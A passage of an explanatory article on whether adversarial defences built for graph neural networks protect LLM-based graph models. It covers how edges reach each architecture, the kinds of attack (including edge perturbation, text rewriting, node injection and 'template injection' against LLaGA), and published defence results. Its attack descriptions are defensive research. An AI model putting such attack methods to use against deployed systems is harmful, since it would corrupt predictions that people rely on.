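# Do defences designed for graph neural networks protect LLM-based graph models?

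## How GNNs and language models read a graph, and what it means for a defence to transfer

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for data made up of objects (nodes) and the links between them (edges), such as papers and citations or web pages and hyperlinks. Its standard task is node classification, in which it is given the classes of some nodes and predicts the classes of the rest. A GNN bases each prediction partly on a node's neighbours, so an attacker who adds a few false edges can change the prediction. Since 2019, researchers have built defences that prune suspicious edges, aggregate neighbours robustly, repair the graph or train on perturbed data. Since about 2023, large language models (LLMs) have taken over part of the GNN's work on graphs whose nodes carry text, and in some designs they do all of the prediction. Whether the older defences still help depends largely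 on how each new model receives the edges.

### Text-attributed graphs and message passing

*Harnessing Explanations* (He, Bresson and colleagues, 2023) defines a text-attributed graph by its nodes, an adjacency matrix *A* that records which pairs of nodes share an edge, and one text per node. Its example is ogbn-arxiv, a citation network in which each node is a computer-science paper and the node's text is the paper's title and abstract.

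In a small example citation graph, paper A is about machine learning and cites papers B and C, which are also about machine learning. Papers D and E are about databases and have no link to A. The task is to assign A to its field.

A text encoder first turns each text into a vector. The older encoders count words (a "bag of words"), while newer ones are language models. Suppose that the vector has only two entries, one for machine-learning content and one for database content, with B = (1.0, 0.0), C = (0.8, 0.2) and D = E = (0.0, 1.0). The GNN then combines each node's vector with those of its neighbours, a step known as message passing. He and colleagues write layer *k* as

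$$h_i^{k} = f^{k}\left(h_i^{k-1},\ \mathrm{AGG}(\{h_j^{k-1} : j \in N_i\})\right)$$

Here $h_i^{k}$ is the vector for node *i* after *k* layers, $N_i$ is the set of its neighbours, AGG is a summary such as a sum or a mean, and $f^k$ is a trained function that combines this summary with the node's previous vector. At layer 0 the vectors are the encoder's output.

If the summary is a mean, A's neighbourhood is (0.9, 0.1), which clearly indicates machine learning. An attacker who adds an edge between A and D moves it to (0.6, 0.4). A second false edge, to E, moves it to (0.45, 0.55), and the neighbourhood now indicates the wrong field although the text of every paper is unchanged. In general, one false neighbour with vector *x* shifts the mean *m* of *d* real neighbours by (*x* − *m*)/(*d* + 1). If A had twenty real neighbours instead of two, the first false edge would shift each entry by about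 0.04 rather than 0.3. Nodes with few neighbours are therefore easier targets, so HeuristicAttack, one of the attacks used in *Robustness in Text-Attributed Graph Learning* (Lei, Yi and colleagues, 2025), picks them more often.

The effect also spreads to other nodes in later layers. At the second layer, A's altered vector enters the averages of B and C, and content from D's neighbours reaches A. In a GNN with *k* layers, one added edge can alter the vector of any node within *k* − 1 steps of either end.

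Averaging neighbours helps because of homophily, the tendency of connected nodes to belong to the same class. A common measure of homophily is the share of edges that join nodes of the same class. Around paper A, the attack lowers this share from two out of two to two out of four. HeuristicAttack directly reduces homophily by removing edges within classes and adding edges between them. Several defences also depend on homophily, since they expect papers linked by a genuine citation to have similar texts.

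Edges improve accuracy beyond what the texts provide more on some graphs than on others. He et al. compared a GNN (GraphSAGE) with a plain neural network that ignores edges, giving both the same language-model features. On Cora, a small citation graph, the GNN scored 92.9% and the plain network 87.8%. On PubMed, a graph of diabetes papers, the scores were 96.2% and 95.7%, and on a set of arXiv papers from 2023 or later they were practically equal. Lei et al. found that giving fine-tuned LLMs the neighbours' texts raised accuracy substantially on two shopping graphs, Computer and Photo, but very little on PubMed. Where edges add so little, a model could survive a structural attack simply by relying on the text.

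### The language model as text encoder

The least disruptive way to add a language model is to have it produce the node features and leave the prediction to a GNN. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2024) call this role "LLMs-as-Enhancers", as opposed to "LLMs-as-Predictors", in *Learning on Graphs with Large Language Models (LLMs)*. The combined model is an LLM-enhanced GNN.

TAPE, the method of He and colleagues, does this in stages. It prompts GPT-3.5 with each paper's title and abstract to get a ranked list of likely classes and an explanation. It then trains two copies of DeBERTa, a much smaller language model, to predict the class, one from the original text and the other from the explanation, and uses their internal vectors as node features. The ranked list provides a third set of features. TAPE then freezes all the features, trains a separate GNN on each set and averages the predictions. A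 simpler method uses a general-purpose sentence encoder such as E5, with no training on the graph. *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models (LLMs) in Learning on Graphs* (2023) reports that replacing TAPE's fine-tuned language model with E5's large version improved overall performance.

In both designs, only the GNN uses the edges. False edges therefore cannot alter the features, and any defence that accepts a feature matrix and an adjacency matrix can run without modification. On ogbn-arxiv, He and colleagues needed 1.73 and 1.40 hours to fine-tune the two language models but under four minutes to train the GNN, and testing a defended GNN does not require fine-tuning the language models again.

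Some encoders break this separation. He and colleagues describe earlier work that fine-tuned a language model to predict a node's neighbourhood from its text. If an attacker corrupted the graph before that training, the false edges would shape the features, and a defence that cleaned only the GNN's input would come too late to prevent this.

### The language model as predictor, fed through a projector

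In a GraphLLM, the LLM itself produces the class name. One family of these models gives the LLM the graph as vectors. A small trained network called a projector maps each vector into the LLM's word embedding space, and the LLM processes the result like another word in the prompt.

*LLaGA* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) offers two ways to prepare the vectors, which expose the model to false edges differently. The first is a neighbour tree of fixed size, with the node to be classified at the root. LLaGA samples ten of that node's neighbours, then ten neighbours of each of those, which gives 111 positions. If a node has too few neighbours, LLaGA fills the gaps with placeholders that have zero vectors. The projector maps each position separately, so the vectors are not averaged before they reach the LLM.

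Paper A has only two real neighbours, so eight first-level positions in this tree are empty. A false edge to D puts D in one of them and up to ten of D's neighbours below it, so a single edge can fill 11 of the 111 positions without displacing any real neighbour. Sampling gives some protection to a node with twenty real neighbours, because a single false neighbour has only a 10-in-21 chance of being selected at the first level.

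Chen and colleagues also attach to every position a Laplacian embedding, a vector that encodes where the position sits in the tree. The tree has the same shape for every node, so LLaGA computes the embedding once, and changing the graph's edges cannot alter it. The false edges act by changing which nodes fill the tree. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graph-aware Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Olatunji, Boenisch and colleagues, 2025) treats the embedding as a second path by which the graph's structure enters LLaGA and cites it in explaining the model's sensitivity to attack, which does not fit the original definition.

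LLaGA's alternative is a hop-averaging template. It starts from the node's own text vector $h_v^0$ and computes

$$h_v^{i} = \frac{1}{|N_v|} \sum_{u \in N_v} h_u^{i-1}$$

for successive hops. Each result becomes one vector in the prompt; Chen and colleagues used four hop embeddings. This is the plain mean of the example above, with no trained weights, and a false edge shifts it by the same amount. The node's own text keeps a vector to itself, which no edge can touch. With either template, training changes only the projector.

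The studies of LLaGA's robustness did not all test the same computation. Lei and colleagues ran the hop-averaging template with Mistral-7B as the LLM, while Olatunji and colleagues describe a setup that uses the neighbour tree and Vicuna-7B.

GraphPrompter keeps a GNN in front of the LLM. In *Can we Soft Prompt LLMs for Graph Learning Tasks?*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2024) take all nodes within three hops of the target, run a GNN over that subgraph and project the resulting vector into the LLM's input space. They place the vector before the target's text and pass both to a frozen LLaMA2-7B. The GNN and the projector are trained together on the LLM's answers. Edges therefore determine both which nodes enter the subgraph and how messages pass between them, but the target's text reaches the LLM intact. In principle, a robust GNN could replace the ordinary one.

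GraphGPT (Tang, Shi and colleagues, 2023) also puts a graph encoder before the LLM but trains it beforehand. This pre-training aligns three vectors with one another: the encoder's vector for a node, the vector of the node's text, and the average text vector of its neighbours. For each prediction, GraphGPT samples a subgraph around the target and turns every node in it into one "graph token". The prompt also contains the target paper's title and abstract. After pre-training, the encoder and the LLM stay fixed and only the projector learns. False edges can therefore enter through the sampling and the encoder's message passing, and also through the neighbour averages if the edges were present during pre-training. Changing the encoder's aggregation rule would probably mean repeating the alignment, which makes it harder to add a defence to GraphGPT than to GraphPrompter.

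It is unclear how much these models use the graph. *A Graph Talks, But Who's Listening?* (2025) points out that a projector model resembles soft prompting, which trains a few free vectors at the start of the prompt and gives the LLM no graph. Comparing the two isolates the graph encoder's contribution, and Liu and colleagues had reported results for this comparison with GraphPrompter. With a frozen LLM, replacing the soft prompt with a graph-based one raised accuracy on Cora from 70.3% to 80.2%. The gain was 2.4 points on PubMed and 0.2 points on a sample of the ogbn-products shopping graph. When they also fine-tuned the LLM, the gain on PubMed shrank to about 0.1 points. When the edges contribute so little to accuracy, a small loss under a structural attack would be poor evidence that the design is robust.

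### The language model as predictor, fed with neighbours' texts

The other family of GraphLLMs puts the neighbours' texts into the prompt. From this family, Lei and colleagues tested SFT-neighbor (SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning). It ranks the target node's direct neighbours by their number of edges and keeps at most six. The prompt contains the target's text, the texts of those neighbours, the list of classes and an instruction to answer with a class name only. The LLM is Mistral-7B, fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.

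Edges here only determine which texts go into the prompt. The model has no adjacency matrix and does not explicitly average over neighbours. Any weighting happens in the LLM's attention layers, which process the false neighbour's text alongside the target's own, and the LLM can in principle treat the false neighbour's text as irrelevant.

The limit of six excludes a false neighbour if the target already has six neighbours with more edges, but a false neighbour with very many edges is included and displaces a genuine text. In Cora, however, the average paper has only four neighbours, so for many nodes the limit excludes no neighbours.

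Some models use both vectors and text. *GraphInfer-Bench* (2026) tested a hybrid version of LLaGA that follows each direct neighbour's graph token with that neighbour's title. On a patent graph, adding the titles raised the score on one of the benchmark's tasks from 0.063 to 0.497 and on another from 0.047 to 0.883. The gain suggests that projected vectors lose information that plain text preserves. In this hybrid, a false edge adds both a vector and a title to the input, so a defence has to remove both.

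### Kinds of attack

Lei and colleagues treat the attack as an optimisation problem in which the attacker chooses new edges and new texts to minimise the model's accuracy on the target nodes, with one limit on the number of changed edges and another on the number of changed texts. An attack can change only the edges (a structural attack) or only the texts (a text attack). Text attacks vary widely in severity. Guo and colleagues substituted individual words, whereas Lei and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rewrite whole texts so that they did not fit the node's own class or, where possible, the classes of its neighbours.

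A node-injection attack adds new nodes, with their own texts and edges, and leaves existing texts unchanged. In one such attack on Cora, Lei and colleagues inserted 60 nodes with about 17 edges each. The attack that Olatunji and colleagues call template injection is a structural attack, despite its name, because it adds edges to bring distant nodes of the graph into the empty positions of LLaGA's neighbour tree.

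The perturbation rate expresses the attack budget as a share. For edges, Guo and colleagues define it as the number of changed edges divided by the number of original edges. Cora has 5,429 edges and 2,708 nodes, so a 20% rate means about 1,086 changed edges, or about 0.8 changed edge-ends per node, since each edge has two ends. Text rates are shares of nodes instead. Lei and colleagues replaced the texts of 40% of the test nodes in one setting and 80% of the training nodes in another. Because the two rates measure different things, a 40% text attack is not necessarily twice as strong as a 20% edge attack.

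A poisoning attack corrupts a model's training data, while an evasion attack alters the model's input after it has trained on clean data. Olatunji and colleagues tested both attacks on two projector models, LLaGA and GraphPrompter. For poisoning, they built LLaGA's node sequences from a perturbed graph, re-encoded that graph for GraphPrompter, and retrained both projectors. For evasion, they trained both models on the clean graph and introduced the false edges only at prediction time.

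Evaluations also differ in whether the test nodes are present during training. Lei and colleagues keep them out of training in their evasion tests, because a model trained on the whole clean graph could score well under attack by having memorised it. They report that the evasion tests of Guo and colleagues and of Olatunji and colleagues included the test nodes in training, so those results may somewhat overstate the models' robustness.

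Attackers rarely compute an attack on the LLM itself, which would be slow and require access to its parameters. They compute it on a surrogate, a model of their own that takes less computation, and apply the resulting changes to the target. Lei and colleagues' main structural evasion attacks used a simple GNN, the graph convolutional network (GCN), with bag-of-words features. Guo and colleagues attacked their LLM-enhanced GNNs directly, with full knowledge of the model, but for the LLM predictors they used a GCN surrogate with features from Sentence-BERT, a small language model.

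A target model can look well defended only because the attack was tuned to a different surrogate model. When Lei and colleagues tuned a word-substitution attack to a GCN with features from the small language model MiniLM, that GCN scored 57.3% on Cora under attack, while a GCN with RoBERTa features scored 87.4% on the same altered texts. The second GCN had no added defence and differed only in its encoder.

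### Three tests of transfer

A defence that works for GNNs transfers to an LLM-based model if it can be attached to that model, its assumptions still hold there, and it raises accuracy under attack without lowering accuracy on clean data too much.

Attachment is a question of architecture.

| Model | How edges enter | Where a defence can act | What then needs training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNN with TAPE or E5 features | Message passing in the GNN | Edge list, aggregation rule, GNN training | GNN |
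| LLaGA, neighbour tree | Choice of nodes for the tree | Edge list, sampling rule, projector training | Projector |
| LLaGA, hop averaging | Untrained means over neighbours | Edge list, the mean itself, projector training | Projector |
| GraphPrompter | Three-hop subgraph and GNN | Edge list, aggregation rule, joint training | GNN and projector |
| GraphGPT | Sampled subgraph and pre-trained encoder | Edge list, projector training; the encoder's aggregation only with new pre-training | Projector, possibly the encoder |
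| SFT-neighbor | Choice of up to six texts | Edge list, neighbour ranking, prompt wording, fine-tuning | LoRA matrices |

Every model in the table starts from an edge list, so a defence that only edits that list can in principle be applied before any of them. A defence that replaces the aggregation rule requires a model with an aggregation step, and neither LLaGA's neighbour tree nor SFT-neighbor has one before the LLM. If the defence only has to handle evasion attacks, some edits to the edge list may not require retraining.

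A defence can attach to a model and still fail because its assumptions do not hold. Edge pruning relies on the encoder giving genuinely linked nodes more similar vectors than falsely linked ones, and changing the encoder changes those similarities. A robust average assumes that false neighbours are a minority, which is no longer true for paper A once it has two false edges. Graph repair relies on regularities such as homophily, which the attacker may have disturbed. Training on perturbed data assumes that later attacks resemble the perturbations used in training. Defences that compare texts also assume that the attacker has not altered the texts, which is false in a text attack.

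The safest way to measure a defence's effect on accuracy is to compare the same model with and without it, within one study, on the same data split and under the same attack. Percentage losses can mislead when models start from different accuracies. On Cora, Olatunji and colleagues measured a clean accuracy of 0.89 for LLaGA and 0.60 for GraphPrompter, so a relative loss of 20% would leave them at 0.71 and 0.48. Clean accuracy also varies between studies, as Liu and colleagues had reported 0.802 for GraphPrompter on a dataset also called Cora.

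A defence can lower accuracy on clean data so much that it isn't worth using, even if it helps under attack. Lei and colleagues trained a version of GraphGPT on corrupted texts to make it robust, but its clean accuracy on Cora fell from 81.1% to 66.8%, and they dropped it from the comparison. Training with false edges lowered the same model's clean accuracy by less than half a point. Whether a loss between these extremes is acceptable depends on how often attacks occur. If a defence loses *c* points on clean inputs and gains *g* points on attacked ones, it raises average accuracy when the attacked share of inputs exceeds *c*/(*c* + *g*). For example, a defence that loses two points and gains ten is worthwhile on average if more than one input in six is attacked. Someone who cares mainly about the worst case would accept it at a lower share.

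Defences against structural attacks can also be compared with a classifier that uses only the text, a baseline missing from studies that report only GNNs and GraphLLMs. Adding false edges does not affect this classifier's accuracy. If a defended model under attack scores lower than a text-only classifier with the same encoder, discarding the graph would have worked better than the defence.

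## Pruning edges by text similarity in GNNs that use language-model features

Edge pruning deletes or down-weights edges between nodes with dissimilar features. It can run on an LLM-enhanced GNN without changing the language model, but how well it works depends heavily on which model supplies the features.

### GCN-Jaccard and its cosine version

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data*, began with a GNN that learned a weight for every edge. They suspected that this helped against attacks because the model gave low weights to edges between nodes with few features in common. For the target node they examined, every neighbour in the clean graph had some similarity to it, so every edge with zero similarity came from the attack. Learning the weights therefore seemed unnecessary, and they replaced it with a filter that runs before training.

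This filter, GCN-Jaccard, treats each text as a set of words. For nodes *u* and *v* with word sets $W_u$ and $W_v$, it computes the Jaccard similarity

$$J(u,v) = \frac{|W_u \cap W_v|}{|W_u \cup W_v|}$$

If one paper contains the words "graph", "neural", "network" and "attack" and another contains "graph", "network" and "defence", they share two of five distinct words, and *J* is 0.4. GCN-Jaccard deletes every edge whose score falls below a cutoff and trains an ordinary GCN on the rest. It checks each existing edge once, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of edges. Lei and colleagues tried cutoffs of 0.03, 0.05 and 0.1, which remove only edges between papers with hardly any words in common.

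Language models produce dense vectors, in which nearly every entry is non-zero, so there is no set of words to compare. Counting shared non-zero entries would give almost every pair a score near 1, and the filter would delete nothing. The usual replacement is cosine similarity,

$$s_{uv} = \frac{x_u \cdot x_v}{\lVert x_u \rVert\, \lVert x_v \rVert}$$

which equals 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. *GANI* (2022), a paper on attacks that add new nodes, makes this substitution for datasets with continuous features. Lei and colleagues tested the cosine version as a separate defence, Cosine-GCN.

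The choice of similarity measure had a large effect in their poisoning test on Cora with RoBERTa features. At a 30% perturbation rate, HeuristicAttack lowered a plain GCN's accuracy from 84.0% to 69.6%. Under the same attack, GCN-Jaccard scored 69.8% and Cosine-GCN 79.9%. GCN-Jaccard did barely better than the undefended GCN, as one would expect if its filter deleted almost no edges.

### GNNGuard

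Cosine-GCN decides once, before training, which edges to keep. Zhang and Zitnik (2020), in *GNNGuard*, moved the decision into the GNN and repeated it at every layer. At layer *k*, GNNGuard computes the cosine similarity $s_{uv}^{k}$ between the current vectors of each node *u* and its neighbour *v*, and converts the similarities into weights:

$$\alpha_{uv}^{k} = \frac{s_{uv}^{k}}{\sum_{w \in N_u} s_{uw}^{k}} \cdot \frac{n_u^{k}}{n_u^{k}+1}, \qquad \alpha_{uu}^{k} = \frac{1}{n_u^{k}+1}$$

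Here $n_u^{k}$ is the number of neighbours with non-zero similarity. The node's own vector has weight $\alpha_{uu}^{k}$, and the neighbours share the rest in proportion to their similarity. If a node loses all its neighbours, its own vector has a weight of 1, so the model classifies the node from its text alone.

A small trained function next takes the edge's weights in both directions, and GNNGuard sets the edge to zero if the function's output is below a cutoff. Writing $\hat{\alpha}_{uv}^{k}$ for the weight after this step, GNNGuard blends it with the weight from the previous layer,

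$$\omega_{uv}^{k} = \beta\, \omega_{uv}^{k-1} + (1-\beta)\, \hat{\alpha}_{uv}^{k}$$

with β between 0 and 1, so that an edge's weight changes gradually between layers. The GNN then multiplies each neighbour's message by ω. Lei and colleagues describe GNNGuard more simply, as attention with a cutoff on the cosine similarity, and they chose the cutoff from 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 according to accuracy on clean validation data.

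Zhang and Zitnik tested GNNGuard against attacks that target a node by changing its neighbours' edges. In one result on Cora, such an attack reduced accuracy from 82.6% to 41.0%. GCN-Jaccard raised it to 52.0% and GNNGuard to 66.5%. Averaged over five GNNs and four datasets, GNNGuard improved accuracy by 22.6% over no defence. It did less well in later comparisons. Lei and colleagues attribute this to the features used there, which were word counts or TF-IDF, a variant that gives rare words more weight.

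### A worked example

Suppose a paper in Cora has five neighbours, whose cosine similarities to it are 0.71, 0.64, 0.58, 0.31 and 0.22. Lei and colleagues computed a cutoff of 0.503 for Cora with RoBERTa features. Pruning at this cutoff removes the edges to the last two neighbours and keeps the other three.

With three neighbours left, the formula above gives the paper's own vector a weight of 1/4. The remaining neighbours' similarities add up to 1.93, so the neighbour with similarity 0.71 gets a weight of 0.71/1.93 × 3/4 = 0.276. The same calculation gives the other two weights of 0.249 and 0.225.

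Without the cutoff, the two least similar of the five neighbours would have weights of 0.105 and 0.075, or 0.18 together. A plain mean over the paper and its five neighbours would give them 0.33. Reweighting alone therefore roughly halves their influence, and the cutoff removes the rest.

If an attacker added those two edges, the defence has worked as intended. But the edge to the neighbour at 0.31 could be a real citation, perhaps to a statistics paper whose method the citing paper uses, and then the model has lost evidence. The similarity score is the same in both cases.

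### What pruning assumes

Pruning relies not only on homophily and genuine texts but also on false edges joining nodes that are less similar than real neighbours. There is some evidence for this last assumption. *DefenseVGAE* (2020) says that GCN-Jaccard is based on the observation that attackers tend to connect nodes with different features, and that the method works only where nodes have features. Nodes in a text-attributed graph always do. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) found that the strongest attacks mostly added edges, whichever model they targeted. This favours pruning, because pruning cannot restore edges that an attacker has removed. HeuristicAttack, by contrast, adds and removes edges with equal probability, so pruning can undo only part of the damage. That may be one reason why Cosine-GCN stayed 3.4 points below its clean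 accuracy in the poisoning test above.

Text similarity is also only a proxy for class. When Mujkanovic and colleagues designed attacks against GCN-Jaccard, the resulting edges connected nodes of different classes as often as those in attacks on a plain GCN. They concluded that Jaccard similarity is unsuited to filtering edges between classes. An attacker can evidently find pairs of nodes that belong to different classes but share enough words to pass the filter.

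Attackers who add new nodes have even more freedom, since they choose the features as well as the edges. In *GANI*'s tests, five older attacks lowered GCN-Jaccard's accuracy on Cora by at most about two points from 83.6%, while the paper's own node-injection attack lowered it to 78.4%.

Pruning may also leave damage that changes to training can repair. In *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness of GNNs against Structural Attacks*, Ai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that GCN-Jaccard had 75.2% accuracy on Cora after Mettack, a poisoning attack, changed 20% of the edges. Introducing the graph's structure progressively during training raised accuracy to 81.2% with the same pruning.

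### The text encoder decides how well pruning works

Lei and colleagues ran GNNGuard with four encoders against the structural evasion attacks that they had tuned to a GCN with word-count features, at a perturbation rate of 20%. The results on Cora, in per cent, were:

| Encoder | Plain GCN, clean | Plain GCN, attacked | GNNGuard, clean | GNNGuard, attacked | GNNGuard's rank under attack, of 13 GNNs |
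|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 86.0 | 66.1 | 82.3 | 67.2 | 11 |
| Mistral-7B | 86.8 | 73.1 | 85.5 | 73.4 | 8 |
| MiniLM | 86.4 | 72.4 | 82.8 | 82.8 | 2 |
| RoBERTa | 87.8 | 73.3 | 83.6 | 83.6 | 2 |

With word counts as features, GNNGuard scored only one point more than an undefended GCN. With MiniLM or RoBERTa features, it scored over ten points more, and its mean accuracy under attack matched its clean accuracy to two decimal places. The filter must have removed nearly all the false edges, or at least those that could change a prediction.

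Word counts were a serious handicap for GNNGuard only on some graphs. With them it ranked first on CiteSeer and on WikiCS, a graph of Wikipedia articles, where it scored 75.0% under attack while a plain GCN fell to 20.4%. Better encoders still clearly helped. Over all ten datasets, GNNGuard's average rank was 5.0 with word counts, the fifth best of 13 models, and 2.8 with MiniLM, the best.

The weak result with Mistral-7B shows that a larger language model does not necessarily provide better features for pruning. On Cora, GNNGuard with these features scored 0.3 points more than a plain GCN. It did much better than the GCN on WikiCS (80.8% against 34.9%), but on PubMed the difference was only 2.3 points.

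Lei and colleagues' published code suggests a reason. The encoder they call RoBERTa is all-roberta-large-v1, and their MiniLM is all-MiniLM-L6-v2. Both are sentence encoders, trained to give related texts similar vectors and unrelated texts dissimilar ones, so the cosine similarity between two vectors tends to reflect how close the texts are in meaning. Mistral-7B is a general instruction-following model that was not trained for this. Testing a Mistral model retrained as a sentence encoder would be a good check on this explanation, because it would separate the effect of training from that of size.

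The encoder also mattered under poisoning. On Cora, Cosine-GCN beat a plain GCN by 0.6 points with word counts, 8.2 with MiniLM and 10.3 with RoBERTa.

### Overlapping similarities

To explain the differences between encoders, Lei and colleagues compared the similarities of edges within a class with those of edges between classes. For a cutoff τ, they defined

$$P_{\text{preserve}}(\tau) = P(s \geq \tau \mid \text{same class}), \qquad P_{\text{filter}}(\tau) = P(s < \tau \mid \text{different classes})$$

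A perfect encoder would have a similarity cutoff at which $P_{\text{filter}}$ and $P_{\text{preserve}}$ both equal 1. In practice, the similarity distributions for edges between classes and edges within them overlap, and any cutoff inside the overlap keeps some edges between classes or deletes some within them. A higher cutoff raises $P_{\text{filter}}$ and lowers $P_{\text{preserve}}$.

One of their measures of overlap is the separation score,

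$$d = \frac{\mu_{\text{same}} - \mu_{\text{different}}}{\sqrt{(\sigma^2_{\text{same}} + \sigma^2_{\text{different}})/2}}$$

which is the distance between the two mean similarities, divided by their typical spread. Another is the highest value that the average of $P_{\text{preserve}}$ and $P_{\text{filter}}$ reaches at any cutoff. Deleting edges at random would give an average of 0.5.

RoBERTa and MiniLM separated edges within classes from edges between classes better than word counts, TF-IDF or Mistral-7B, though the separation was far from clean. On Photo, a graph of photography products, RoBERTa had the best trade-off, but a cutoff that removed 80% of the edges between classes kept only 40% of those within classes. The average of these two rates is 60%, not far above the 50% expected by chance.

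GNNGuard could block an attack on Cora completely despite this overlap because the distributions describe the original graph's edges, while the defence has to catch edges that an attacker added. A real citation between fields usually reflects some shared subject matter. An attacker who ignores the defender's encoder often connects papers with nothing in common, and those edges are easier to detect. The overlap is therefore probably more useful for estimating how much pruning reduces performance on clean data than how many false edges it catches, unless the attacker deliberately chooses similar pairs.

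### Choosing the cutoff

A defender can compute a cutoff from $P_{\text{preserve}}$ and $P_{\text{filter}}$ instead of tuning it. Lei and colleagues did this in Guardual, a variant of GNNGuard with one cutoff for training and another for testing. The training cutoff maximises

$$0.7\,P_{\text{preserve}} + 0.3\,P_{\text{filter}}$$

and the testing cutoff gives both terms a weight of 0.5. In an evasion attack the training graph is clean, so there is little reason to prune it heavily. GNNGuard's single cutoff has to serve both phases, and choosing it by accuracy on clean validation data favours values that let many false edges through.

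The table gives Guardual's cutoffs for RoBERTa features and the accuracy (%) of three models on clean data and under the 20% structural evasion attack.

| Dataset | Guardual cutoffs, training / testing | Plain GCN, clean / attacked | GNNGuard, clean / attacked | Guardual, clean / attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.250 / 0.503 | 87.8 / 73.3 | 83.6 / 83.6 | 84.3 / 84.0 |
| PubMed | 0.360 / 0.633 | 88.8 / 82.9 | 90.2 / 90.1 | 89.8 / 89.5 |
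| WikiCS | 0.283 / 0.433 | 84.9 / 31.5 | 83.0 / 83.0 | 84.5 / 83.1 |
| ogbn-arxiv | 0.320 / 0.540 | 73.3 / 45.3 | 71.2 / 71.2 | 72.2 / 72.2 |
| Photo | 0.000 / 0.476 | 86.5 / 57.4 | 83.1 / 63.0 | 79.8 / 73.8 |
| Computer | 0.000 / 0.457 | 89.2 / 55.1 | 82.4 / 63.1 | 77.4 / 71.3 |
| Reddit | 0.000 / 0.177 | 67.8 / 65.2 | 58.6 / 58.6 | 62.2 / 61.6 |

A cutoff that works on one graph can be useless or destructive on another. The testing cutoffs range from 0.177 on Reddit to 0.633 on PubMed, even with the same encoder. PubMed's papers are all about diabetes, so even those from different classes have similar texts, and Lei and colleagues found that the similarities of both kinds of edge cluster around 0.6. In the worked example, PubMed's cutoff would also remove the neighbour at 0.58, while Reddit's would keep all five neighbours.

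Computing a cutoff this way requires edges whose two nodes both have known classes. If a defender knows the classes of a random 60% of nodes, about 36% of edges qualify, or almost 2,000 on Cora. If the defender knows only 10%, about 1% of edges qualify, or roughly 54 on Cora, and the estimated cutoff would be much less reliable.

Under attack, Guardual scored 8.2 points higher than GNNGuard on Computer and 10.7 points higher on Photo, but its clean accuracy was 5.0 and 3.3 points lower. A partial explanation is that the training cutoff on these graphs is zero, so Guardual trains on nearly all the edges and then makes predictions with many of them missing.

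That design also limits Guardual to defending against evasion attacks. If the attacker poisons the training graph, a training cutoff of zero leaves nearly all the false edges in place.

### The cost on clean data

Even GNNGuard loses accuracy on Computer, where it scored 82.4% on clean data, compared with 89.2% for a plain GCN. Edges matter a great deal on this graph, where adding neighbours' texts raised the accuracy of a fine-tuned Mistral-7B from 77.2% to 89.7%. Products that customers buy together can belong to the same category but have different descriptions, so a text filter deletes many useful edges. On PubMed, where edges contribute little, GNNGuard was slightly more accurate than the plain GCN even without an attack.

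On WikiCS, GNNGuard loses 1.8 points on clean inputs and gains 51.5 on attacked ones, so by the formula *c*/(*c* + *g*) from the previous section, it raises average accuracy if more than about 3% of inputs are attacked. The threshold is 29% on Cora and 46% on Computer. Weaker attacks raise the threshold. When Lei and colleagues halved the perturbation rate to 10%, GNNGuard's gain on Photo shrank from 5.7 points to 3.0, less than the 3.4 points it loses on clean data.

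The fine-tuned Mistral-7B without neighbours, which uses only text, scored higher than GNNGuard under attack on nine of the ten datasets, all except Cora. On Photo, it scored 80.8% and GNNGuard scored 63.0%. The comparison is uneven because fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model takes far more computation than training a GNN on fixed RoBERTa features. But for a defender who has the computing power to fine-tune the larger model and mainly fears false edges, ignoring the graph would often have been the better defence.

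### Graphs with low homophily

If a graph has a share *h* of edges within classes, pruning changes that share to

$$h' = \frac{h\,P_{\text{preserve}}}{h\,P_{\text{preserve}} + (1-h)(1-P_{\text{filter}})}$$

For example, with the values from Photo, 0.4 and 0.8, if 80% of edges join nodes of the same class, pruning raises this share to 89% and keeps 36% of all edges. If only 30% do, pruning raises the share to 46% and keeps 26% of all edges. Each node then has fewer neighbours, and most of the remaining ones still belong to another class. If similarity is unrelated to class, pruning removes edges without changing *h*.

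Edges between nodes of different classes can also be useful. In a graph of transactions, fraudulent accounts may deal mostly with ordinary customers, and a GNN can learn to recognise that pattern. Pruning by similarity would delete many of the edges that form it. It would also keep the edges added by the most natural attack on such a graph, in which fraudulent accounts link to similar accounts to look less unusual.

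Pruning edges by text similarity can perform worse than no defence when text is a poor guide to class, as on Reddit. The nodes there are users classed by level of engagement, and two users who write about the same subject may differ in engagement. GNNGuard scored 58.6% both with and without the attack, while a plain GCN scored 65.2% under attack. The attack had lowered the GCN's score by only 2.6 points, so a defence had little to recover.

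Part of GNNGuard's loss on Reddit probably comes from its tuning. The lowest cutoff available was 0.3, well above the 0.177 that Lei and colleagues computed for Guardual. Guardual scored 61.6% under attack, which was still 3.5 points worse than no defence.

The result was milder on Instagram, where the classes are personal and business accounts. GNNGuard scored 2.7 points lower than a plain GCN on clean data but 3.5 points higher under attack. Pruning can therefore help under attack even when the classes are not topics, but a defender should compare it with a plain GNN on their own graph before using it.

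## Robust aggregation: limiting the influence of false neighbours

Robust aggregation changes how a GNN combines a node's neighbours, so that a few unusual ones can move the result only slightly. Edge pruning, by contrast, judges each edge separately. In an LLM-enhanced GNN, the robust rule replaces the ordinary mean and the language model stays unchanged. GraphLLMs are harder to defend this way because some of them have no averaging step to replace.

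### How many false neighbours a median can withstand

Suppose a node has five real neighbours, whose vectors have the values 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 in one entry. Their mean is 1.04 and their median is 1.0. If an attacker adds two false neighbours with the value 6.0, the mean rises to 2.46 but the median rises only to 1.1. If the false values were 600, the mean would be about 172 and the median would still be 1.1.

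Statisticians describe this resistance by the breakdown point, the smallest share of the values that an attacker must replace to move the result arbitrarily far. For a mean of *n* values it is 1/*n*, since one value is enough. Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, give the breakdown point of their robust average, the soft median, as

$$\epsilon^* = \frac{1}{n}\left\lfloor \frac{n+1}{2} \right\rfloor$$

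where the brackets mean rounding down. With seven values, an attacker must control four. As *n* grows, the share approaches one half.

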